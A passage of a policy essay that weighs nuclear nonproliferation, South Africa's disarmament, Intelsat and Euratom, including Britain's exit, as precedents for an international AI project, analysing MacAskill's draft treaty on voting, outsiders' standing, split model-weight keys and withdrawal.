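Governments had a chance of stopping the trade because it involved so many parts. Libya's largest order was for 10,000 advanced centrifuges with around 100 parts each, so the network had to make and ship about a million components. In October 2003 authorities intercepted a German ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya, which renounced its weapons programme two months later.

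A trained AI model would be much easier to pass on, because it is a file that the seller can copy and still keep. The buyer would need chips to run it, but far fewer than the seller used to train it. An AI holdout could therefore spread its technology before members noticed, and one sale to a member could undermine the monopoly from inside.

### South Africa disarmed before it joined

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons, dismantled them itself and then joined the NPT. Stumpf (1995), an official at the state Atomic Energy Corporation who led the dismantling, describes a small programme that completed six bombs. It cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the exchange rate of the time.

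Stumpf argues that isolation pushed South Africa towards the bomb. In 1976 the United States refused to deliver fuel for a research reactor that was already under inspection, and kept South Africa's payment. After the 1978 law it also blocked fuel for a nuclear power station. He believes these measures ended what little influence the United States had over South Africa's programme.

His own dates support only part of this argument. South Africa began building its enrichment plant in 1971, and its leader approved the development of nuclear explosives in 1974, both before the fuel dispute. Isolation therefore did not start the programme. It may have helped turn it into a weapons programme, since the explosives were officially for peaceful purposes until about 1977. South Africa also feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, and had trouble buying conventional arms because of its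 racial policies.

President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme soon after taking office in 1989, when the threat in the region had eased and political reform had made international acceptance possible. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, when dismantling was essentially complete. It did not tell inspectors about the bombs, and the treaty did not require it to. In their first report, in September 1992, the inspectors noted discrepancies in the uranium accounts but no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. De Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993.

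Inspectors then compared the plant's records with its uranium. By September 1993 they were satisfied that South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it could have made. The work took almost two years, even though the government was unusually cooperative and the inspectors could measure the material. A state that closed a secret AI programme could hand over its chips for counting but could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy of its models.

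### Why the treaty survived its holdouts

After the 1998 tests, the Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* warned that the world might begin racing towards widespread proliferation. Since then only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states, and its programme was already under way. The NPT could work with a few states outside it partly because it had never depended on a monopoly. Five of its members already had bombs, and countries such as Sweden still had reason to remain without them despite India's arsenal.

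An AI monopoly could tolerate outsiders only if they stayed far behind. Finke assumes that if the NATO countries and China signed a limit on training, states outside it would start with much less capability. India and Pakistan show how a state with capable engineers and a strong reason to try can close part of such a gap.

The slow growth of the new arsenals also gave other governments time to adjust. India has only about 190 warheads more than half a century after its first explosion, because each additional weapon requires more bomb material. Once an AI developer has trained a model, it can immediately run many copies, limited mainly by the number of chips it has. Members would therefore have much less time to negotiate with an AI holdout, unless it had too few chips to make much use of its model.

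No holdout has used a nuclear weapon in war. Governments keep bombs mainly to deter others, so an arsenal can serve its purpose while sitting in storage for decades. A frontier AI system is valuable when people use it, so a holdout would want to use its own for business, research and perhaps developing a better one. Members would then see the holdout gaining from its refusal every day, which they never saw with Israel's undeclared bombs.

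Most countries also did not face a nuclear-armed enemy nearby, the way India faced China and Pakistan faced India, so they could give up a weapon they did not urgently want. Few states could build frontier AI either, which would keep the number of serious holdouts small. But any state with enough chips might want the economic benefits, even if none of its neighbours had such a system.

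## Intelsat and the proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications system, had a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and Intelsat survived even though rivals eventually took much of its business. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill used it as the model for a joint AI project. His draft keeps Intelsat's weighted voting but has no clause on withdrawal.

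### How Intelsat began

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites. It could have built a global system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history from a research organisation in Oxford. It chose instead to work with other countries, mainly because it wanted a quick propaganda victory and influence in the developing world. It also wanted to forestall the telephone company AT&T, whose planned satellites would mostly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a few government directors, to set up the system with foreign partners.

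In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Their aim was a single global commercial satellite system, according to the preamble in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964). Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return they got a share of the revenue and free access to the inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

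Votes depended on each country's expected use, which gave the United States about 61%. Newcomers could never hold more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below half. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, which looks like a slip, because a 17% cut would have taken it to 49.9%.)

The United States still needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points, so they could then help the United States overrule the Europeans.

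The European governments accepted these terms partly because the members promised to negotiate permanent ones later, when Europe expected to be stronger. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements of 1971 took effect in February 1973. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, according to the text in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Important board decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes or the agreement of all but three members, whatever their shares. The United States could block most decisions under the first rule, but it needed three allies to stop a proposal under the second.

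### Leaving with money but no satellites

A member could withdraw from Intelsat without giving a reason. Under *Article XVI*, as reproduced in the Japanese space agency JAXA's collection of space law, withdrawal took effect three months after the member gave notice. The member lost its votes immediately, so it could not obstruct decisions during those three months. It still had to pay its share of contracts that Intelsat had already authorised.

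Intelsat owned the satellites, so a departing member could not take one, but it did get its investment back. To calculate the payment, Intelsat subtracted depreciation and debts from the original cost of its assets, made some adjustments for unpaid returns, and multiplied the result by the member's percentage share. If the net value was $500 million, a member with a 4% share would have a stake worth $20 million. If Intelsat had already signed contracts that required another $100 million from its members, the departing member would owe $4 million of that, and Intelsat would pay it the remaining $16 million over several years, with interest. Departing members apparently also kept rights they had acquired through membership, such as permission to use Intelsat's inventions.

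Members could also avoid an amendment they disliked by leaving before it took effect. Amendments needed approval from the Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote, and ratification by enough members. They then bound every member, including those that had voted against them. But an amendment could not take effect until at least eight months after the Assembly approved it, and a member needed only three months to leave. The MIRI draft would not give its members the chance to leave before an amendment bound them.

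States also gave up little by leaving, because Intelsat served non-members. Its treaty required equal charges for everyone who used the same type of service, and the board could set terms of access for operators in non-member countries. A state that left would lose its vote and its return on capital but could remain a customer.

The UN's text records one withdrawal, by the Republic of China (Taiwan), which gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left three months later. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977. Taiwan probably left more because of the question of which government represented China than because of anything to do with satellites, so its departure is weak evidence of whether these terms encouraged members to leave.

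### Rivals inside and outside

A member could compete with Intelsat without leaving it. The interim agreements had ruled out regional systems, but the definitive ones included a procedure for setting them up. Under Article XIV, a member that wanted separate satellites for international public services had to give Intelsat the details and consult the Assembly. The consultation was meant to keep the two systems from interfering with each other and to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat.

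Once a state consulted it, the Assembly had six months to give its findings, but only as recommendations. The other members could expel a state that skipped the consultation, since that would breach the treaty. They would have found it harder to expel one that consulted them and went ahead against their advice. A state planning a domestic system had to consult only about technical compatibility, and the treaty did not apply to satellites used solely for national security.

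The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* describes it as an open international organisation, so it was not reserved for Soviet allies, but it remained small. The Soviet Union was behind in satellite technology and had less use for an international system because most of its long-distance communication was domestic.

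Intelsat's members damaged it more than the holdout did. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, and regional systems such as Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Arab countries followed in the 1980s. Private American companies also wanted to launch international satellites. The American government was willing to let them sell or lease only capacity that customers did not connect to the public telephone network, because telephone traffic was Intelsat's main business. It admitted that no such restriction could be "air-tight", according to an American regulatory document in JAXA's collection. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took most of the telephone traffic between fixed points anyway.

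States did not leave in large numbers as the monopoly weakened. Intelsat had 114 members when Rein and Frank wrote *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, and membership had passed 135 by the mid-1990s. A government could support a regional rival and still use Intelsat to reach the rest of the world.

Members privatised Intelsat in 2001. By then competition had pushed down its prices in rich countries, and because its rules required uniform prices, poor countries paid less too. Forethought argues that rich countries no longer wanted to support this arrangement, and that the end of the Cold War had removed the American motive for it.

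A small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), still oversees the successor company's duty to serve the whole world and tries to protect the orbital positions that the member states hold in common. Several of these positions have been lost in recent years, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). The national administration responsible for registering the position at 177° East asked to cancel the registration four days before an amendment that strengthened the protection took effect. One government could give up a position that belonged to all the members because it controlled the registration. A joint AI project would have a similar problem if its data centres stood on one member's territory.

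Intelsat's history offers more hope that an organisation can survive competition than that a monopoly can. Intelsat could tolerate rivals because they took revenue but did not stop its satellites from working. Under a rule like Article XIV, a member of an AI monopoly could end the monopoly by building its own frontier system after six months of consultation.

### MacAskill's nine founders

MacAskill's proposal is much stricter than Intelsat, its model. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes a project that would build AGI and then superintelligence, and attaches a short treaty text. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

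The proposal for an Intelsat for AGI has two main aims. A monopoly would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments, when even a pause of a few months might be valuable. Sharing control among several countries would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship that controls superintelligence.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and MacAskill chose the others for their place in the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. Other governments and very large companies could buy equity in the project, but the companies would get no votes.

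The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10^27 FLOP, and would accept checks to confirm that those models could not meaningfully automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal. It would let members build and run much larger systems, which would give them experience and equipment if they later decided to leave.

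The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's central idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions, which would make the project more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

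### What good standing buys

States could stay outside the project and still benefit from it if they were in good standing. A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and had not made cyberattacks or other aggressive moves against members. A state that failed either condition would lose the benefits and all AI-related trade.

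| | Member | Outsider in good standing | Outsider not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^27 FLOP | With approval | With approval | No approval |
| Advanced chips | Right to buy | No promised right to buy | No AI-related trade |
| The project's models | Access | Cheap but restricted access | No access |
| Profits | Return on its investment, and the outsiders' benefits | Part of the reserved 10% of equity | None |
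| Promise not to use AI against its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |

The profits could be large in total but small for each country. Brazil has about 2.6% of the world's population. If every country were in good standing, Brazil would receive about 0.13% of the project's equity based on its population and about 0.03% from the portion split equally among countries. If the project earned $1 trillion in a year and paid all of it out, Brazil would receive about $1.6 billion. Access to the models and to trade in AI products would probably matter more to Brazil than this dividend.

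The line about chips may matter most for breakout time, because only members get a right to buy frontier chips, which the draft describes as Nvidia's H100 or better. An outsider could therefore comply for years and enjoy the benefits without building up the hardware for a quick breakout, unless it made its own chips.

The promise about sovereignty is more troubling. The project would promise countries in good standing a fair share of newly valuable resources and that it would not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. The draft lists these as benefits that other outsiders do not receive, so a disobedient state would lack a promise that its neighbours have. MacAskill may only have meant to give outsiders an incentive to cooperate, but a government that read the draft might reasonably see a threat in it, particularly if it believed the project was close to superintelligence.

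Good standing is a better offer than India had from the nuclear suppliers before 2008. It would work best on states that wanted AI for their economies but were unlikely to build a frontier system. China could bear exclusion more easily because it has a large home market and its own chip industry. A government that expected its own programme to succeed within a few years might accept losing trade until then.

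### Who decides an outsider's standing

Deciding whether a non-member is in good standing would count as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes under the treaty text. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67%, just over the required 66.7%. Everyone other than the United States would together have 48%, so no vote on a non-member's standing could pass unless the United States agreed.

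The margin is so narrow that every founder's vote would matter. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, each would have slightly less than 2%. If one refused, the other founders would together hold about 65%, and the United States would need votes from countries that had bought in later.

The numbers change if companies buy equity, because their shares carry no votes. The United States would then hold 52% of the equity but a larger part of the votes that remained:

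| Equity without votes | American share of votes | All nine founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 67% |
| 10% | 58% | 74% |
| 22% | 67% | 86% |
| 33% | 78% | 100% |

If 22% of the equity were non-voting, the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes alone. Companies could create that much non-voting equity by buying nearly all of the 23% on sale. The draft is unclear about whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. If it did not, companies would need to buy only 12%.

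At that point the United States could decide by itself which countries were in good standing and could amend the treaty, since both are major decisions. MacAskill's main proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, but the attached treaty text omits this rule. Leaving it out of the treaty would be a serious mistake, because the rule would preserve the allies' influence however much equity companies bought.

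Even with the founders' rule, if an American ally outside the project trained a forbidden model, the United States could veto any attempt to take away the ally's good standing. The suppliers' treatment of India suggests that the United States might put a strategic partnership first. The draft does not specify whether countries start in good standing. If they had to win it by a vote, the United States could also use its veto to keep a compliant rival waiting indefinitely.

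### An interim term instead of an exit

The draft has no withdrawal clause. Its terms are interim, and members will make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A founder that became unhappy with the project before then would have no agreed way to leave. As with MAGIC, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would probably count against a right to withdraw.

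Forethought chose an interim term because it thinks the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and it does not want today's governments to fix the project's rules permanently. But a promise to renegotiate is a weak substitute for a withdrawal right. If AGI arrived in 2030, members might have to wait until 2035 for new terms. They could also disagree about whether it had arrived, because the definition is demanding. An expert committee would decide if necessary. The draft does not list appointing this committee among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose the experts with its simple majority.

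MacAskill's draft also leaves open what happens if members cannot agree on definitive arrangements. Finke's agreement would lapse at the end of its term unless the parties renewed it. Intelsat's interim agreement continued until the definitive one replaced it, and any interim member that did not join the new agreement could get its money back. MacAskill's draft has no such buy-out. An ally that had paid $20 billion for 2% of a $1 trillion training run might stay only because it could not recover the money.

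Renegotiation helped the Europeans in 1971 because the American lead in satellites had shrunk. Five years after AGI, the United States might be further ahead than when it signed, particularly if most of the companies doing the work were American. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to accept interim terms if it expects its dominance to grow. In that case, the allies might also prefer to settle permanent terms early, while Washington still needed their chips and money.

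### Splitting the model among the founders

MacAskill proposes technical limits on the founders as well as voting rules. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and divide them so that no founder could unlock them alone. He suggests a cryptographic method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which would let any six of the nine founders recover the key.

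In this method, the key is a large number, *k*. The project picks a random polynomial of degree five that has *k* as its constant term:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder receives the value of *f* at a different point. Any six founders can combine their values to work out the polynomial, including *k*, but five would learn nothing about the key because their values are consistent with every possible *k*.

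If New Zealand, Canada and Germany leave and refuse to use their pieces, the other six can still unlock the weights, but only if they all agree, so each of them has a veto. If South Korea then leaves as well, the remaining five cannot unlock the weights unless a country that has left helps them. They still have their data centres and could train a new model.

After a third founder left, the remaining six could prepare for this by unlocking the weights once and dividing a new key so that any four of them could use it. They would have to do so before a fourth founder left. The draft does not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of the original nine or of those still in the project, so it is unclear whether the six would be entitled to make this change.

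The split therefore gives any four founders a practical way to stop the project, although none of them has a legal right to withdraw. That might be useful if the United States ignored a serious danger, but four governments could also threaten to stop the project to win concessions on something else.

Voting power and control of the keys would lie with different countries. The eight smaller founders would have only 15% of the equity but eight of the nine key pieces. If they left together, they could unlock any copy of the weights they held, run the model on their half of the computing power and shut the United States out. An American president would probably recognize this risk before signing.

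### If the United States left

The kill switches and the divided weights are meant mainly for the opposite case, in which the United States takes control of the data centres on its soil after the project has built AGI. In principle they would be a strong restraint, because the United States would have one piece of the key and need five more. The other founders could turn off the American data centres and continue elsewhere. This is an improvement on the geographic balance of 1946, which would have let each host keep whatever it seized.

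In practice, the locks on the model's weights would be weaker. Computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that controlled a working data centre might be able to copy them. Special chips could keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but they would have to withstand tampering by American intelligence agencies with sole control of the building. If the United States failed to copy the weights, it could hire the engineers who built the model and train another one.

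The kill switches have the same weakness as those that Scher and colleagues considered, since a departing state could disable them first. The proposal gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to the switches but does not state whether one leader could act alone. If so, New Zealand's leader could shut down the whole project because of a mistaken warning. If all nine had to agree, the United States could veto a shutdown directed against it. Applying the six-founder rule for the weights to the switches would be a sensible compromise, although six governments might take too long to agree.

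MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns part of the hardware and can destroy only that part. This would be easier to accept, but a departing United States would keep the chips it owned, which would be more than half of the total if ownership followed equity.

The United States would have less reason to leave than other members because it would control most decisions. By staying, it would share the cost of training and keep its priority access to chips. It would be most tempted to leave if its allies blocked a major decision, such as releasing a powerful model, or if it no longer wanted to share a finished system.

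The other founders could then refuse to supply the United States. The Netherlands makes lithography machines that no other country can currently replace, and Japan, Germany and South Korea also provide important parts of the supply chain. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not be a founder, and it depends on American military support. A supply ban would also take time to hurt the United States, which would already have half of the project's computing power. The ban would work best while the United States still needed several more generations of chips to reach AGI. Once the project had succeeded, the United States might be able to use the AGI to replace its foreign suppliers.

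## Euratom and Britain's departure from it

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) legally owns the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states, and a small agency must sign the contracts to supply nuclear material there. Euratom's members today are the members of the European Union. Six countries founded it in 1957 under a treaty with no exit clause. The treaty gained one in 2009, and Britain used it to leave in 2020. Britain left with its reactors, its fuel plants and about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, and no government tried to stop it.

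### What Euratom owns

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials" the property of Euratom. The term covers plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but not natural uranium. Euratom becomes the owner when a government or company in a member state produces or imports the material.

This ownership has little effect on daily business. Whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the rules on inspection, supply and safety. Euratom records its value in a special account, but the holder bears any gain or loss. If a German utility's enriched uranium fell in value from €50 million to €40 million, the utility would bear the whole €10 million loss.

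Ownership also adds little to Euratom's power over a company that breaks the rules. The European Commission, which acts for Euratom, can take nuclear material away from an offender. But this power also covers natural uranium, which Euratom does not own, so the power cannot depend on ownership. The Authority that the American consultants designed in 1946 would have had much firmer control, because it would also have run the dangerous plants, which Euratom leaves to governments and companies.

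### How the Supply Agency uses its monopoly

The Euratom Supply Agency, which began work in 1960, has the exclusive right to conclude contracts for ores, uranium and fissile materials from inside or outside the Community. It also has first option on any of these materials that the members produce. Read literally, these rules would make the Agency the only dealer in nuclear fuel, and every utility would have to order from it.

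In practice, utilities find their own suppliers. Under the Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), a utility may invite offers and negotiate freely, then send the finished contract to the Agency. The Agency normally decides within 10 working days, and the contract is void without its signature. The Agency would match buyers with sellers itself only if it found regular supply in danger. Companies that enrich or process someone else's uranium and then return it need only notify the Agency.

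The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the Agency's contract team as small and reports that it handled 259 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. According to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency*, a company can appeal to the Commission if the Agency refuses a contract, but the few companies that tried all lost. In the 1990s the German operator Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems went to court over a condition that kept uranium from former Soviet states out of one of its contracts, and the European courts sided with the Agency.

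The Agency has real power, but the EU uses it cautiously, as its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows. The Agency may refuse any contract that could prejudice the treaty's objectives, which include secure supply. Yet the EU had taken no direct measures against Russian nuclear materials by the time of the Agency's report on 2024. The EU's imports of Russian uranium then rose by about a quarter, to about €181 million in the first eleven months of 2025, according to an analysis of Eurostat data by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. In January 2026 the Commission told reporters that it was still preparing a ban, Gazeta.ru reported. Several members have Russian-designed reactors, for which non-Russian companies have only recently begun to make fuel, so those members could not easily have obeyed a sudden ban.

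### A monopoly that leaves out weapons

Euratom is still probably the nearest thing to a working supranational monopoly over a dangerous material. It is supranational because it acts directly on companies in its member states, without asking their governments for permission each time. Its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice to order it, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court president's approval afterwards.

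The Commission can also punish companies. Its mildest sanction is a warning, but it can withdraw financial or technical help, place a company under outside management for up to four months if the company's government agrees, or take away its nuclear material. An ordinary arms control body would have to ask a government to do these things.

Euratom's inspections do not cover material that a member is processing for military use or has placed in a military establishment. France was a founding member, but membership did not require it to stop developing nuclear weapons, and it tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty took effect.

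Euratom therefore has a monopoly on owning fissile material and on approving its supply, but not on the ability to make bombs. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a body that held legal title to every advanced chip and countersigned every sale. It would be far weaker than MAGIC, because its members would run the data centres and keep their military ones closed to inspectors.

### From an unlimited treaty to Article 50

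Article 208 of the Euratom treaty states that the members concluded it "for an unlimited period". The treaty originally included no right to withdraw. An unlimited term does not by itself forbid departure, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty also has no end date and lets its members leave. But a member that tried to leave Euratom without the others' consent would have faced the presumption in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, or the similar rule in customary law, that a treaty with no exit clause gives no right to leave.

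Governments nevertheless treated departure as possible. Britain joined the European Communities, including Euratom, in 1973 and held a referendum in 1975 on whether to stay. A vote to leave would have forced its partners to decide whether they could object. Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, left in 1985, but only after every member had agreed to amend the treaties. Its departure is a precedent for part of a state leaving by consent.

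The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009, settled the matter. It added Article 50 to the Treaty on European Union and Article 106a to the Euratom Treaty, which applied Article 50 to Euratom. Under Article 50, a member may decide to withdraw "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". It notifies the European Council, which consists mainly of the members' heads of state or government, and then negotiates the terms. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is none, two years after the notice. Extending the two years requires the agreement of the departing member and all the others.

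A state can leave without extraordinary events and without giving a reason. The other members can refuse it good terms, but they cannot keep it in. The long notice period encourages both sides to settle practical questions, and the automatic end of membership gives the departing state some protection against endless negotiation.

### Why Britain left both organisations

Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, and the ballot paper did not mention Euratom. Theresa May gave notice of withdrawal from both in her letter of 29 March 2017. Her government argued that the two were legally joined because Euratom relies on EU institutions, including the Commission and the Court of Justice.

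Critics replied that Euratom has its own treaty and its own legal personality. Article 106a gives them some support, because it replaces "the Union" with "the European Atomic Energy Community" when Article 50 is applied to Euratom. That substitution would be odd if no state could leave one without the other. May's letter also gave notice under the Euratom treaty in a separate sentence. Staying in Euratom alone might have been lawful, but Britain would have needed the other members' cooperation, as well as special arrangements for its seats in the shared institutions and for a court whose authority May had promised to end.

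Britain and the other members extended the two-year period three times, so Britain left on 31 January 2020, 34 months after giving notice. Euratom's rules continued to apply during a transition that ended on 31 December 2020. The process took 45 months from notice to the end of the transition, nearly four times the notice period in the MIRI draft.

During the negotiations, the Court of Justice held in *Wightman* (2018) that a member may revoke its notice without the others' permission, provided that it does so unequivocally and unconditionally before it has left. A state that revokes its notice under Article 50 stays a member on unchanged terms, and would have to begin the two years again if it later decided to leave. This rule would have defeated North Korea's claim that only one day of its old notice remained.

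### Who got the plutonium

The two sides settled ownership in Article 83 of the Withdrawal Agreement. Euratom's title to the fissile material in Britain ended with the transition period, and whoever had the right to use the material became its owner. Most of the plutonium passed to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for Britain's older nuclear sites.

Around 24 of the 140 tonnes of plutonium belonged to foreign customers, mainly Japanese. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the other 116 tonnes were enough for about 14,500 bombs. Euratom did not ask Britain to export this material or to make it unusable.

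Euratom protected the interests of the remaining members. Where a company in the EU had the right to use nuclear material stored in Britain, the Commission kept several of its old powers, including the right to require that the material be stored under its supervision. Britain took over Euratom's inspection equipment at British sites, agreed to pay for it, and accepted responsibility for its own spent fuel and radioactive waste.

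Intelsat could keep its satellites when a member left because they were in orbit. Euratom's property was in British buildings, and Euratom could not have recovered the plutonium without the British government's help. If an AI consortium held legal title to its members' chips, that title would probably be worth as little when a member left, unless the consortium could also disable or remove the chips.

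### New inspectors and new supply agreements

Until the end of 2020, inspectors from Euratom checked Britain's civil nuclear sites, and the IAEA inspected a smaller selection. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018 so that a British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, could take over Euratom's work. That June, Britain also signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA to replace one that had included Euratom. In the Withdrawal Agreement, Britain promised a system as effective as Euratom's, with equivalent coverage.

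Foreign inspectors therefore lost much of their role. Britain's agreement with the IAEA, like the earlier one, has inspectors choose sites from a list that Britain supplies and lets Britain withdraw material from inspection for reasons of national security. British officials now do most of the routine checking of British companies. The other members accepted this from a state that already had nuclear weapons, but might not have accepted it from a state without them.

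Trade was more urgent, because Britain had relied on Euratom's agreements with other suppliers. American law generally forbids exporting reactor fuel and major components to a country without a nuclear cooperation agreement, and Britain's newest working nuclear power station, Sizewell B, uses an American design. In 2018 Britain signed agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia to replace Euratom's. It already had its own agreement with Japan, which the two governments later updated. Britain signed an agreement with Euratom in December 2020.

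| Subject | As a member | After the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of civil plutonium and enriched uranium | Euratom | Whoever had the right to use it |
| Contracts to supply nuclear material | Signature by the Supply Agency | No signature for purchases from outside the EU |
| Routine civil inspections | Mainly Euratom | Mainly the Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| IAEA inspections | At selected civil sites | At selected civil sites |
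| Nuclear trade with the United States | Under Euratom's agreement | Under Britain's own agreement |
| Nuclear weapons | Outside Euratom's control | Outside Euratom's control |

These suppliers were outside Euratom but had considerable influence over the terms of Britain's exit, because Britain needed credible inspections to keep trading with them. An AI monopoly might be able to impose conditions on a leaver in the same way, through the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment, but only if the leaver still needed their products.

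### Formal and practical exit together

Britain left Euratom with the means to do what its rules had forbidden. These rules barred companies from diverting civil material from its declared use and from buying nuclear material without the Agency's signature. After 2020 neither rule bound Britain, which still had its reactors, the enrichment plant at Capenhurst, the plutonium stores at Sellafield and the people who ran them. Under the MIRI approach, Britain would have had to give up the equivalent of these before leaving.

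Britain gained very little dangerous capability by leaving Euratom. It had tested its first bomb in 1952, more than 20 years before it joined, and Euratom's exemption for military material had protected its weapons programme throughout its membership. The government raised its ceiling on nuclear warheads to 260 in March 2021, less than three months after the transition period ended, but it could have done so as a member.

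Britain has also continued to build up its civil industry. The Euratom Supply Agency reports that in 2024 the government announced up to £300 million for a more highly enriched fuel that some advanced reactors need. Part of the money will go to a plant at Capenhurst, which is expected to start operating in 2031. The loss was clearer in research, where Britain left Euratom's fusion programme and decided in 2023 to fund its own instead of rejoining.

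### The courts on whether membership is permanent

European judges had argued about the meaning of membership long before Britain left. In 1964 Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer, refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the industry. He claimed that this broke the treaty that created the European Economic Community, Euratom's sister organisation. Italy's government replied that an Italian court had to apply the Italian law, because it was passed after the treaty.

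In *Costa v ENEL*, the Court of Justice rejected the government's argument and held that the members had created a Community of unlimited duration with real powers, and had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights". A member could not override Community law by passing its own law. Otherwise the same rule might apply in Germany but not in Italy, depending on which laws each parliament had passed most recently.

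The court applied similar reasoning to Euratom in 1971, in *Commission v France*. French bodies had made supply contracts without the Supply Agency. The treaty allowed the Council to confirm the rules on supply after seven years, and France argued that they had lapsed because the Council had not done so. The court ruled against France, reasoning that members could take back powers they had given to a Community of unlimited duration only if the treaty expressly provided for it.

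Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described membership very differently in its Maastricht judgment of 1993, when it had to decide whether Germany could lawfully join the new European Union. It held that Germany remained a sovereign state and one of the "masters of the treaties". Although Germany had joined for an unlimited period and meant to stay, it could ultimately end its membership unilaterally. The treaties had no exit clause at the time, so the judges derived this freedom from the nature of an association of states.

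In its Lisbon judgment of 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited Article 50 and held that neither the other members nor the Union's institutions could prevent a member from leaving. The court stressed that a departing member need not give reasons, that it could leave without an agreement after two years, and that only it could judge whether it had followed its own constitution. A member's obligations therefore lasted only as long as it chose to remain, and the court treated this as evidence that the member was still sovereign.

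The judgments conflict less than they appear to. Costa wanted a court to set aside a national law while Italy remained a member, and nobody in the case asked whether Italy could leave. A state may have to obey all the rules while it is a member and still be free to leave. The judgments do conflict over whether a state could have left unilaterally before 2009. The German judges would have allowed it, while the reasoning in *Commission v France* suggests that the Court of Justice might not have. Article 50 removed most of this conflict by adding the express provision for taking back powers that the Court of Justice had said was missing. In *Wightman*, the Court itself called withdrawal a sovereign right.

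Britain's departure supports the German account of membership under Article 50. British courts gave priority to European law while Britain was a member, and Parliament ended that priority by statute when it left. The "permanent" limitation had lasted about 48 years, counting the transition. Britain's exit does not settle the harder question of whether a state could remain sovereign in a monopoly it had no right to leave.

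### Why nobody tried to stop Britain

Britain was an ally of most Euratom members through NATO, and its government said it wanted to continue nuclear cooperation. Britain already had nuclear weapons, so its exit did not create a new nuclear power or shorten anyone's breakout time. It also remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under IAEA inspection. If Germany had announced it was leaving Euratom, ending foreign inspections and keeping its fissile material, its neighbours would surely have been more alarmed, even though Article 50 gives it the same right to leave.

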